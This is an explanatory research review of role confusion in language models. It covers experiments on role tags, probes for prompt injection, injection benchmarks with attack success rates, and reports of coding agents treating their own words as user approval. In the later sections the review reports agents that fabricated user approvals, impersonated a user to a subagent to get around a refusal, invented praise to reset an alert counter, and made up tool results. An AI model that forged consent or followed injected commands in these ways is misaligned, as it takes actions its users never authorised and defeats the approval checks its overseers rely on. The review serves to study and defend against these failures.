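Models may come to rely on wording because training gives them little reason to rely on the role tag. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that a model can resist an attack either because it has identified the text's role or because it has learned what attacks look like. Most training and testing cannot distinguish these two explanations, since the attacks always appear in the user's text.

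Wang and colleagues tested whether a model tracks roles by changing where a suspicious sentence appeared. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with a published method for giving system messages priority. The system message then described, for example, a bot that gives general financial tips and must refuse to recommend specific investments. The researchers added a sentence telling the model to ignore its constraints, either in the user's message or in the system message. Only whoever writes the system message has the right to lift those constraints, so a model that tracks roles should refuse less often when the sentence appears there.

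Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% of the time when it was in the system message. After fine-tuning, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. Fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to the source of the sentence, but an ordinary test, with attacks only in the user's message, would have shown an almost perfect defence.

Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model, on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks. The system message always held the instruction, and the user's text was material to work on, even if it looked like a request. If the system message said to classify questions and the user wrote "What if humans could live forever?", the right reply was "Hypothetical". They tested the model on a different task, checking a password, with attacks collected from online games in which people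 try to trick a model.

| Attacks resisted | Gandalf Summarization | Gandalf Ignore | TensorTrust extraction | TensorTrust hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| After training | 90% | 86% | 33% | 33% |
| After adding swapped examples | 94% | 94% | 96% | 72% |

After the first round of training, the model scored well on two of the four sets, but its output hardly changed when the researchers swapped the system and user contents in their validation examples. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data removed much of this weakness and produced the figures in the last row.

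The retrained model had another shortcut. Real system messages often open with general remarks such as "You are an AI assistant". When Wang and colleagues put such remarks before the main instruction, the model began to follow the user's text. In one test, accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% after the first few insertions. Placing the same remarks after the instruction lowered accuracy much less.

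The cause might have been what the remarks said or just the distance they added, so the researchers tested distance alone. In one version they inserted empty tokens. In another they kept the text the same and changed the position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. In both versions, the model treated the system's instruction less like an instruction the farther it was from the start, because the model had learned to give authority to whatever came first.

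More examples can counter each shortcut, but Wang and colleagues expected new shortcuts to keep appearing as long as the real signal was weak. They therefore strengthened the signal by fine-tuning with a wide gap between the positions of system and user tokens. If the last system token has position *k*, the first user token normally has position *k* + 1. They gave it *k* + 1 + *d* instead, with *d* set to 256 or 512, and kept the order within each role unchanged.

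With the first training set, the gap raised resistance to TensorTrust extraction from 33% to 62% in Llama and from 70% to 92% in Gemma, an open Google model. It helped less against hijacking, raising resistance from 33% to 37% in Llama and from 37% to 50% in Gemma. Llama did slightly worse on Gandalf Summarization. Accuracy on ordinary password checks barely changed. Training the model on more distinctive tags had little effect. All these tests used one block of system text followed by one block of user text, whereas Ana's assistant reads a sequence that switches between her, Ben and a dozen emails.

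Ye and colleagues found signs of the same position shortcut in gpt-oss-20b, which they had not fine-tuned for the experiment. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system message at token 100. The untagged text at the start had a Systemness close to 100%, while the real system message had about 5%. Deployed models receive very different input from these shuffled, untagged conversations, but the result suggests why a system message might lose its influence when it comes late.

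### When the system and the user disagree

Another way to test whether a model respects roles is to put one instruction in the system message and a conflicting one in the user's, as *Control Illusion*, by Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), did. According to *How Language Models Choose Sides*, by Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), models often failed to follow the system's instruction. Ye and colleagues list *Control Illusion* among several studies in which swapping the contents of the two roles often left the output unchanged.

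Behaviour alone can't show why such a failure happened. The model may not have registered which instruction came from the system, or it may have registered this and followed the user anyway. Ye and colleagues looked for evidence of the first explanation by running gpt-oss-20b on 160 of the *Control Illusion* prompts and comparing Systemness with Userness before the model answered. The ratio of these two measures predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction, with an AUROC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. Prompt length had an AUROC of only 0.59. Role confusion therefore seems to be involved in these conflicts, but it leaves many outcomes unexplained.

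Balp-Straffon and colleagues designed a newer test with 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as replying in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain prose. As a control, each of the eight models received a single instruction and obeyed it at least 94% of the time. When the instructions conflicted, the models' compliance with the system's instruction ranged from 10% to 96%.

A low figure may only mean that a model prefers one kind of output, or the later of two instructions. The researchers therefore also tested each pair with the instructions swapped. To measure how much the system role adds, they compared these results with tests that put both instructions in a single user message. In Google's Gemma-4-31B, putting an instruction in the system message raised compliance by 45 percentage points over putting it first in the user's message. Gemma-3-27B, whose chat format has no separate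 system role, showed almost no difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, the system message lowered compliance by 29 points.

That last result is hard to explain if the model cannot distinguish the two messages, because then it should not matter which one holds the instruction. Llama-3.1-8B must detect some difference between them and respond to it in the wrong direction. But that difference might be only distance or the boundary between the two messages, so the model need not represent who wrote each one.

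*IH-Benchmark*, by McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), covers more models and adds conflicts between the user and text returned by tools. Across 32 model configurations, compliance with the higher-ranking party ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Compliance averaged 84.6% when a user contradicted the system and 69.6% when a tool result contradicted the user. Models that did well on the first kind of conflict did not always do well on the second.

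The content of the instruction also mattered. Several models were better at resisting instructions in tool results to take unauthorised actions than instructions to change the language or facts of their reply. A model that relied only on how it classified the source should treat both kinds alike when they arrive by the same route. These models probably also respond to how dangerous an instruction looks, which lets them resist some attacks without identifying the source.

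### Misperception or obedience

Ye and colleagues conclude that the failure is perceptual. In their account, the model represents the supplier's sentence as Ana's and then treats it like any other request from her. In the rival account, the model detects that the sentence came from a tool, or at least that something is wrong with it, but acts on it anyway. The remedy depends on which account is right. Clearer role signals would help a model that misidentifies the source but would do little for one that identifies it correctly.

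The best evidence for the rival account comes from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injected command, regardless of whether the model obeyed it. The probes read the model's activations only at the point just before its turn begins. The probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979 AUROC on kinds of tasks, attacks and agent instructions absent from their training data. The eight models tested ranged from 2 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi-K3). So even models that often obey injected commands encode the presence of an injection.

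Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which their probe had detected an injection in Qwen3-8B. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) reports that in 47.0% of them, the model's reasoning explicitly recognised the risk but the model took no defensive action. Another 30.9% contained no explicit discussion of the risk. Taking no defensive action does not always mean carrying out the attacker's command, but the cases in which the model recognised the risk are difficult to describe as a simple failure to notice.

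Still, the probe could detect an injection without identifying who wrote it, by registering a command that doesn't fit the task. Dong and colleagues found nearly as strong a signal in the base versions of two models, which hadn't yet been trained as assistants, with the dialogue laid out in plain text. This makes it less likely that the signal depends on the authority models learn to attach to role tags.

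To find out what the signal meant, the researchers inserted a question at the start of a model's reasoning and compared the probabilities of two possible answers. In Qwen3-8B, the statement that best matched the probe was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond." The model's agreement with this statement predicted whether an injection was present, with an AUROC of 0.947. This result comes closer to showing that the model knows the source, since the statement attributes the directive to a tool output. But a direct question may lead the model to infer something it would not otherwise have used.

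Dong and colleagues also tried a defence in which their software added a short warning to the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe detected an injection. The attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% in Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero in Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers take this as support for a gap between what the models encode and what they do. But the warning also tells the model how to respond, so it is as ambiguous as a note in Ana's context about the supplier's email.

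The two sets of probe results are compatible because the probes measure different things in different places. Ye and colleagues probe the command's own tokens, while Dong and colleagues probe a single later position, where the model has already combined information from the whole text. A command could look like user text at its own tokens and still leave a sign at a later position that something was wrong.

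Gupta and Tembey compared both methods and three others on two newer open models. They tested each model with 2,000 attacks and separated the attacks that succeeded from those that failed. Their study doesn't exactly replicate the earlier one because they adapted the role probe to measure Systemness. Other researchers trained PIShield, a detector, to tell clean prompts from injected ones. The scores are AUROCs for telling attacks from harmless text.

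| Method | Model | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Role probe | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The role probe was better at detecting successful attacks, while PIShield was better at detecting failed ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that models easily recognise and therefore reject blatant attacks, while subtler ones may attract less suspicion and have more influence. On this view, recognising an injection and giving it authority are separate processes, and a role probe is closer to measuring the second.

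Part of the role probe's advantage could come from how the researchers assembled the attacks. They replaced some failed attacks with successful variants that added a sentence presenting the command as authoritative, and that sentence might itself raise Systemness. These variants made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. The advantage was much larger on Qwen, so the added sentence can't account for most of it there.

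### What the probes leave open

The role probes show that wording, claimed labels and position can move a model's activations in the same direction as a real tag, and that this movement, measured before the model responds, correlates with the success of an attack. It is less certain that the movement causes the success, because Ye and colleagues varied it by rewriting the text around the command, and the new text can affect the model in other ways too.

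The probes can't show that the model has lost the real tag. They were trained on neutral passages, where the wording doesn't point to a different tag, so strong wording may mask a tag signal that is still there. The tag does have some effect, since moving user text into tool tags raised Toolness in all four models. A probe trained on requests, questions and web text, each paired with every tag, would have to rely on what the tag alone contributes. If it could still distinguish a request in tool tags from the same request in user tags, the model would still have the tag information, and the failure would be in how it uses that information.

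Userness is also ambiguous. A user tag indicates both who wrote the text and that the model should act on it. A probe trained on tags learns the two together, so a high score for the supplier's sentence may mean that the model attributes the sentence to Ana, or only that it treats the sentence as an instruction. In the first case the model has confused two speakers, and in the second it has given authority to a third party it may have identified correctly.

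Delegation can separate a text's authority from its source. When Ana tells the assistant to do whatever the supplier's email asks, the email gains authority but its author stays the same. If Userness then rises at the email's tokens, the probe is at least partly measuring authority. If Userness doesn't change while the assistant begins to comply, the probe is measuring something closer to the text's source.

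### An experiment that could decide

To find out whether role confusion causes the failure, researchers would have to change the model's internal representation of the role while leaving the text unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, counts probes as evidence about mechanism only once researchers intervene using the directions the probes find. An accurate probe can fail that test. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), which studies how models pick up a task from examples, a probe was right 100% of the time, but no intervention at a single position transferred the task.

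Balp-Straffon and colleagues carried out this kind of intervention on a different quantity. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict which side would win a conflict. The best probe was 97% accurate, compared with 80% for predictions based only on the type of conflict and the phrasing. They then pushed the model's activations towards the system's side while it wrote its answer. On four conflicts, compliance with the system rose from 13.2% to 53.0%, counting only coherent answers. The intervention had little effect in two of the eight arrangements they tried.

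The direction that best separated the two outcomes was almost useless for steering, reaching only 15.6%. The average of four directions, one from each conflict, worked. An accurate role probe may likewise find a direction that has little effect on behaviour, so a failed intervention would not by itself rule out misperception.

Their experiment shows that the model still had the system's instruction available and could follow it when steered. But the direction they steered represents whose instruction the model follows, and a model could have such a direction whether or not it had identified the speaker correctly. Steering the model's representation of the speaker's role would settle the question. Researchers would start with injections that succeed from inside a tool result and leave every word and tag unchanged. At every token of the injected command, they would shift the activations from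 the user direction towards the tool direction, by about as much as a real tag shifts them on neutral text.

If the attacks work because the model misidentifies the source of the command, they should now mostly fail, while the model should still be able to quote the command and finish summarizing the page. Applying the reverse change to a genuine request from Ana should make the model treat her words as information. A push of equal size in a random direction should have neither effect. If the model instead identifies the source correctly but obeys anyway, changing the role should make little difference, but steering the later choice between the two instructions should stop the attacks.

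The answer may differ between models and attacks. Most of the evidence linking role confusion to attack success comes from gpt-oss-20b, and Ye and colleagues note that its roles are unusually easy to separate with a linear probe. Qwen3-8B, which often wrote down the risk and then took no precaution, may fail for a different reason. Running the same intervention on both models would test this.

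## When does a model take its own words for the user's?

In 2026, users of coding agents described an error in which the agent writes an instruction or an approval, acts on it, and then maintains that the user gave it. The agent's own output gains the authority of a principal, even though no attacker has injected a command.

### What users saw

Anthropic's Claude Code lets Claude run commands on a user's computer. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) described two cases from January, after months of letting Claude work without asking permission for each step. In one, Dwyer asked for a preview of a draft article and a list of its five worst typos. Claude listed five and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the typos still in it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude answered, "Ha, no that was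 your message!"

In the other case, Claude had failed to finish a search for cheap flights. It asked whether to rerun the search for the missing routes, then replied to itself that the results it had were enough, adding thanks, small talk and a promise to check the Paris route by hand.

In April, Dwyer added cases from other people. One Reddit user's Claude wrote an instruction to tear down an H100, an expensive AI chip, and then attributed it to the user. In another transcript, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as approval to save the changes.

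Other users had left Claude Code alone to check on training runs at intervals. Between checks, it sometimes wrote itself a message that began with "Human:" and contained an instruction to monitor differently, which it then followed. The users saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Someone else interrupted Claude after a similar message and said they hadn't typed it. Claude agreed and disregarded the message, so a challenge sometimes corrects the attribution, though it didn't in Dwyer's case.

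In all these cases, the model attributes words in the transcript to the wrong speaker rather than inventing them. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), a guide by an independent author, collects bug reports about invented content. In one report, the model made up tool output "and even a user instruction" after part of a batch of tool calls was cancelled or seemed to return nothing.

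None of these reports gives a rate. Dwyer saw the error a few times in one day and then not again for months. He suspected that people notice it only when an agent gives itself permission to do something bad. If a model mistook its own "thanks, carry on" for the user's and nothing changed as a result, probably no one would report it.

### Four possible causes

An explanation has to cover both why a model writes a line in the user's voice and why it later attributes that line to the user.

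If the harness files the model's output under the user role, as Dwyer first suspected, that is enough to explain the second event, because the model reads a genuine user tag. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) examines the saved history of 88 Claude Code threads and finds that 86.7% of 17,305 events in the user role were not plausibly human input. Most of the traffic consisted of tool results and templates that Claude Code had put there. A filing mistake is easy to imagine with so much in one category, but the figure doesn't count mistakes, since a tool result can carry its own label inside a user message.

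Two things make it less likely that the fault lies in Claude Code alone. Private reasoning would be unlikely to include thanks to Claude and a promise to check a website by hand. Also, *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* reports the same problem with Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor, a code editor with a different harness. But Cursor could have a similar fault, and the report allowed that the editor might have injected the messages.

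The model may instead be writing the user's side of the conversation. Normally a model ends its reply with a special marker, and the software then stops it and waits for the user. If the model doesn't produce the marker, it continues with whatever text is likely to come next, and after "Want me to re-run?" the likely text is an answer. The label "Human:" is ordinary text, so it doesn't necessarily stop the model. Anthropic used this label to open the user's turns in an older interface, which may be why Claude falls back on it.

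This accounts well for the small talk about flights, but not for the later denial. If the harness correctly kept the passage in the assistant role, the model must still have taken it for the user's. The role-probe experiments make that plausible, since text that sounded like a user kept a high Userness score even inside the wrong tags. Running a role probe on a turn the model wrote itself would test this directly.

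Automatic messages are a third possible cause. An agent working in the background receives a message from its harness when a timer fires or a task finishes, which happens often in monitoring loops. If that message comes in the user role, it appears where the model expects an answer to its last question. Suppose an agent has asked whether it may delete some files, and the next user message is a notice that a test has finished. The model might read the notice as consent, or write the expected consent itself. This explanation fits the typo case less well, because in Dwyer's account the instruction came straight after Claude's own list.

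Readers also told Dwyer that the error tends to appear when a conversation nears the limit of the context window. That would be consistent with the finding that models lose positional information in long texts. But long sessions also contain more turns and background events, so they would produce more errors even if length had no effect. At most, length makes one of the other faults more likely, since it can't by itself produce words in the user's voice.

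An investigator can't distinguish these causes from a screenshot, because the interface may display a line the same way whatever its role. They would need the exact requests sent to the model, its raw responses, and a record of what the user typed.

| Cause | What the records would show | Change that should stop the error |
|---|---|---|
| The harness mislabels text | The words leave the model as reasoning or a subagent's message, and the next request has them in the user role | Restore the original role |
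| The model writes the user's turn | The words are inside one of the model's responses, and the next request has them in the assistant role | End the response where the user's voice begins |
| A notice passes for a reply | A user-role message that nobody typed arrives while a question is open, and the model then cites an approval | Send the notice in another role, or state that nobody typed it |
| The context is too long | Errors per turn rise with length, whatever the roles | Replay the same final turns after a short history |

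Users can collect most of this themselves. While looking into a different question, the developer yalindogusahin ran Claude Code through a logging proxy, which records the traffic between the harness and Anthropic's servers. With such a record, an investigator can easily run the repair test by replaying the conversation many times from just after "Please deploy", changing only the label on that line. If Claude publishes the draft just as often when the label correctly names Claude as the author, the wrong label didn't cause the publication.

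### What Anthropic changed

The release notes for Claude Code list two relevant fixes. In one, Anthropic corrected a bug that made the harness treat scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other services) as keyboard input. After the fix, these messages could no longer approve a pending action in auto mode, where a classifier decides whether the agent's actions may go ahead. The binding error was in the software, so it could have let an action through even if the model had understood the conversation correctly.

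In the other, Anthropic made notices about background tasks state explicitly that no human input has occurred. The stated purpose was to prevent the agent from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This comes close to acknowledging what users had reported, although the note doesn't include a cause or a frequency. The new notices correct the source attribution without telling the model what to do, so comparing error rates before and after the change would be close to a repair test.

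Anthropic also gives outside developers a way to keep the two kinds of message apart. Its documentation page *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that the model treats a user message as coming from the end user. An application that needs to report a changed file or a shrinking token budget can therefore send a system message mid-conversation. The requests that yalindogusahin recorded from Claude Code had this feature switched on.

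The same page describes the opposite error. If a user types something while the agent is busy, the application can usually pass it on in a system message. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have learned to resist injections in tool results, and they may ignore a system message that comes right after a tool result. Training a model to distrust text near a tool result can evidently make it disregard its real principals too. For these two models, Anthropic tells developers to put the user's words in the user's turn, and never in the same block as an automatic notice.

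### Credit to the wrong author

In milder cases, the model misattributes information or ideas. Users of one search assistant complained that Claude 3.7 kept describing material from its own web searches as something they were "showing" it. Anthropic's message format may encourage this, because it places tool results inside user messages. In Ana's office, if the assistant finds a supplier's bank details on a website and later refers to them as the details Ana provided, a colleague may assume that she has checked them.

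Agents also claim other people's ideas as their own. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents software bugs to fix, along with a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user. A judge model then extracted every statement in which the agent said whose idea something was, such as "I thought" or "the user suggested", and picked out those about the wrong suggestion. In one task, the user had suggested that the bug came from a login form not cleaning its input, and the agent later wrote that it had initially thought this itself. Another agent described the user's suggestion as its own "gut feeling".

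As a control, the researchers ran the same tasks without the suggestion, since an agent might have had the wrong idea anyway. Both models tested claimed the idea in the first person more than twice as often with the suggestion as without it. This shows more clearly that the suggestion influenced the agents than that they were confused about who wrote it. An agent that has just read an idea will discuss it more often, in the first person as well as the third. The suggestions also began with "I think", and the agent may have copied the phrasing. A better measure would be the share of mentions of the suggestion that attribute it to the wrong author.

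The examples show that the confusion can run both ways, but not whether it has one cause, because Wu and colleagues found the pattern in Gemini models, while the self-written turns come mostly from reports about Claude. Testing the same models for both errors would help.

When two agents talk to each other, one can take on the other's role. A common arrangement puts the other agent's messages in the user role, because the format has no role for a peer. Suppose Ana's assistant is negotiating with a supplier's sales agent. After a long exchange, its context is mostly bargaining, and the instruction to buy cheaply is far back. The assistant might begin to speak for the seller, an error known as echoing. Thanking the sales agent for its order would be better evidence of this than accepting a high price, which could just be bad negotiating.

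### Overstating what the user authorised

The cases so far look like honest confusion, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes some that do not. While monitoring its own staff's use of its models, the company found rare cases in which the agent got around a restriction by exaggerating what the user had authorised.

In the clearest case, a user told an agent to "post" a code review. A subagent, which the first agent had started and was directing, refused to post it without an order from the user. The first agent noted in its reasoning that the subagent had refused because "a peer's message isn't consent", and that an instruction placed in the opening user prompt might pass for the user's. It then started a new subagent with a message in which it posed as the user, by name, and claimed to have personally written the review and its six comments.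 The user had written none of them. Auto mode blocked the command.

The first agent correctly distinguished the user from a peer in its reasoning, and used that distinction to try to cause a binding error in the subagent. The subagent would have received an agent's words with a person's name and role attached. Correcting the first agent's idea of who had said what would change nothing, so under the repair test its own failure was not a binding error.

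A second case is harder to classify. An experiment needed computing power that another job was using, and a check required the user's explicit approval before the agent could delete anything. To pass the check, the agent quoted the user as saying "Bypass limit for deletes please", which the user had never written. The agent had mentioned the deletion beforehand and the user had sent an approval message, so the user may have consented to something. The agent could have misremembered that message or knowingly made it stronger.

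In a third, an agent had to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. It had made up the user's name. This was invention rather than a swap, but it left the same kind of false record of human attention.

Anthropic puts the first two cases in a group that made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model), and the third in a group below 0.001%. Each group includes several kinds of behaviour flagged by an automated monitor, so these figures are upper limits for the whole group rather than rates of false approval. At 0.01%, a million completions would still contain up to a hundred flagged events. Anthropic thought that Fable 5.1 might be slightly more likely than its predecessor to distort the user's intent when instructing subagents, but changes to Anthropic's safeguards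 could also explain the difference.

In separate tests, the same model was more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. The two weaknesses could compound each other when one copy of a model writes the claim and another reads it. The model's successor can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, so a single overstated permission could spread to many of them.

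A model's activations give some evidence of whether it is confused or deceitful. Anthropic applied a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns the activations at one token into a written description, to transcripts that its monitoring had flagged. In one pattern, the model took a consequential step that the user hadn't asked for, while its activations represented the user as having approved. In another, the model made something up, and its activations represented the result as fabricated. For example, it claimed to have tested a game strategy that it "never actually ran", according to the descriptions.

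Only the first pattern suggests sincere error. But a model generated the descriptions, so they may be wrong, and the activations came from an early version of Fable 5.1. The transcripts were also chosen because they looked bad, so they can't show how common either pattern is.

Ordinary logs could provide a cruder test. If a model is only predicting the user's next message, the user lines it writes should contain refusals roughly as often as real users' messages do. If nearly all of them permit what the agent was about to do, something is favouring convenient answers. The cause could be a plan to deceive, but training that rewards finished tasks might have the same effect. Public reports can't show whether the lines are skewed towards permission, because people are more likely to notice a false "yes" than a false "no".

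### When the model can supply the approval

An approval step is meant to let a person stop an action. Whether the model is confused or lying matters for how to train it, but either way the step fails if it accepts evidence of approval that the model can write itself.

The check on deletions required the user's approval but accepted a quotation from the agent, because it tested whether approving words existed and not who had typed them. In the webhook bug, the software also misidentified the source of a message. The harness detected that something had arrived but wrongly treated it as input from a person at a keyboard. Dwyer's draft had even less protection. Permission prompts were switched off, so only Claude's reading of the conversation could keep the typos from being published.

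A genuine approval can also cover less than the agent claims. The user who wrote "post" did not agree to a statement that they had written the review. Consent therefore has to be tied to a particular act as well as a particular person. If Ana approves one invoice, the assistant shouldn't be able to use her "yes" as approval for the next one.

Suppose the assistant asks Ana whether to pay the supplier and then writes her reply, "Yes, go ahead," itself. The made-up reply has no effect if the payment software waits for Ana to confirm the amount and the account on her own phone. But if the software relies on the assistant's report that she agreed, it sends the payment before she reads the question.

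## What do prompt-injection benchmarks show about misattributed instructions?

The supplier doesn't need a forged approval if Ana's assistant does what the email asks. Developers measure how often this happens by planting commands in the material an agent reads and calculating the share it carries out, called the attack success rate. This rate measures what the agent did, but whether a failure was a binding error depends on why the agent did it.

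### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four workplaces: an office with mail, calendar and files; a team chat on Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each has data and tools for reading or changing it. A test combines a user task, such as paying the bill in a certain file, with an injection task that the attacker wants done, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

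The software writes the attacker's command into an email, file or web page that a stranger could plausibly control and that the agent has to read for its work. The agent receives the user's request, calls its tools and finds the command in one of the results. When the agent finishes, a short program inspects the state of the workplace. At the bank, it can check whether the agent paid the right bill and whether any money reached the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred fixed checks to a second model acting as judge, because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

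AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which makes 144 cases, and the four workplaces together have 629. There are three scores:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Benign utility | Share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it |
| Utility under attack | Share of cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing harmful for the attacker |
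| Attack success rate | Share of cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal |

Without the two utility scores, an agent that did nothing at all would look perfectly secure.

The main attack posed as a message from the user and told the agent to do another task before the original one. When it named both the user and the model correctly, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The rate varied greatly between tasks. Attacks in the Slack workplace succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker controlled much of what the agent read there. One of the attacker's travel tasks never succeeded. It required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker, and the agent often did only one of the two.

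More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues thought this unsurprising, since a weak model may accept the attacker's command and then fail to carry it out.

Researchers still use AgentDojo, as in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which covers 13 models from six providers. Debenedetti and colleagues intended others to keep adding attacks to the benchmark, because it is easy to build a defence that stops a known attack but fails against a new one.

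### Gray Swan's tests

Many of the prompt-injection scores in Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, come from tests by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic describes two of these tests in its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6.

Gray Swan developed the Agent Red Teaming benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute. The attacks come from an online arena where thousands of people try to break leading models, and Gray Swan selects those that worked on several models. A successful attack makes an agent reveal confidential data, pursue a competing goal, produce prohibited content or take a prohibited action. Because an attack that fails once may work the next time, Gray Swan reports the chance of at least one success in 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Anthropic can't see the 19 scenarios, so it can't train a model on them.

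Shade is an automated attacker that adapts to its target, using search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. It gets up to 200 attempts at each goal. Anthropic also runs its own test of agents that use a web browser, with 389 scenarios and 10 attempts at each. This test counts only injections that reached the model, so a model can't score well by never opening the page that contains the injection.

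The table gives attack success rates for three Claude models with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. None of them had additional safeguards.

| Setting | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 1 attempt | 18.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Coding, 200 attempts | 70.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Computer use, 1 attempt | 41.8% | 28.0% | 17.8% |
| Computer use, 200 attempts | 92.9% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
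| Browser, per attempt | 20.45% | 6.40% | 0.29% |
| Browser, 10 attempts | 54.24% | 18.77% | 2.06% |

In computer use, the model operates a graphical interface as a person would. A stronger version of the attacker Shade raised the attack success rate in this setting from 0% to 78.6% for Opus 4.6, without any change to the model. The earlier version had never succeeded in computer use against Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, and Anthropic worked with Gray Swan to get a stronger one. VentureBeat attributed the contrast between 0% in coding and 78.6% in computer use to moving "that same attack" to a different system, but the attackers were not equally strong.

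Grading can also change a score. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attackers got past Opus 4.5 in 63% of cases within 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic put the figure at 16.5% in the later card. By then, Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors, and Anthropic reported only attacks hidden in outside material and no longer included attacks by the user.

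Human testers who adapt their attacks to a model succeed far more often than fixed test sets do. A low attack success rate on a fixed set therefore shows only that those attacks mostly failed, and a determined attacker could succeed much more often. Fixed sets are still useful for checking whether a new version of a model has become worse at resisting attacks. Automated attackers can succeed even more often than people. OpenAI found that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

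### Newer models

In its system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's external benchmark. In coding and computer use, however, its scores fell between those of two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, so a single ranking of models by resistance to injection would not show how their order changes between tests.

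OpenAI separates direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message, from indirect ones, which arrive in documents, emails or web pages. According to *GPT-6 Astra* (ctsd, 2026), an analysis by a German IT consultancy, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections but failed in 8.5% of scenarios with indirect ones. Claude Opus 5 failed in 4.8%. In October, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Sol also resisted 99.99% of direct injections. Its indirect score of 97.13% means a failure rate of 2.87%. These models all predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, which came out in November.

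The gap between direct and indirect attacks is surprising if models judge instructions by their source. OpenAI's chain of command ranks users above tool results, so a model that tracked sources well should resist a command in a document at least as reliably as one from the user. Direct attacks may be easier to recognise because the attacker often has to argue openly against the developer's rules, while an indirect injection can be an ordinary request in an unusual place. But the two tests probably also differ in what the attacker wants, which could explain the gap even if the models treat both sources the same way.

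A model's robustness to indirect attacks can vary with the route they take. The security company NeuralTrust noted that GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 2026, scored 1.000 for robustness against attacks through connectors (ready-made links to outside services) but 0.910 against those through function calls.

LivePI, another benchmark of indirect injection, covers models from several companies, though none of the newest. Wizwand's May 2026 leaderboard, *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, lists attack success rates of 10.7% against Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6% against Kimi K2.5, 27.2% against GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.8% against GLM-5 and 29.6% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*, the rate is 100% for all five.

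A group chat can include both people who may instruct the agent and people who may not, so the agent could plausibly mistake who has authority. But 15 cases is a small sample. Even if attacks really worked only 82% of the time, all 15 would succeed in about one test out of twenty. The setting is clearly difficult, since attacks succeeded 100% of the time against five models, but we can't tell why from the scores.

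### Two hundred attempts

A success rate for one attempt reveals little about an attacker who keeps trying. In computer use, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 worked 17.8% of the time. Suppose that every attempt had this same chance, whatever the goal and whatever had happened before. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would then be:

1 − (1 − 0.178)<sup>*n*</sup>

That comes to 79% after 8 attempts and 98% after 20. After 200, the chance that every attempt had failed would be about 1 in 10<sup>17</sup>. Shade actually reached 78.6% of its goals in 200 attempts, about what the formula gives for 8.

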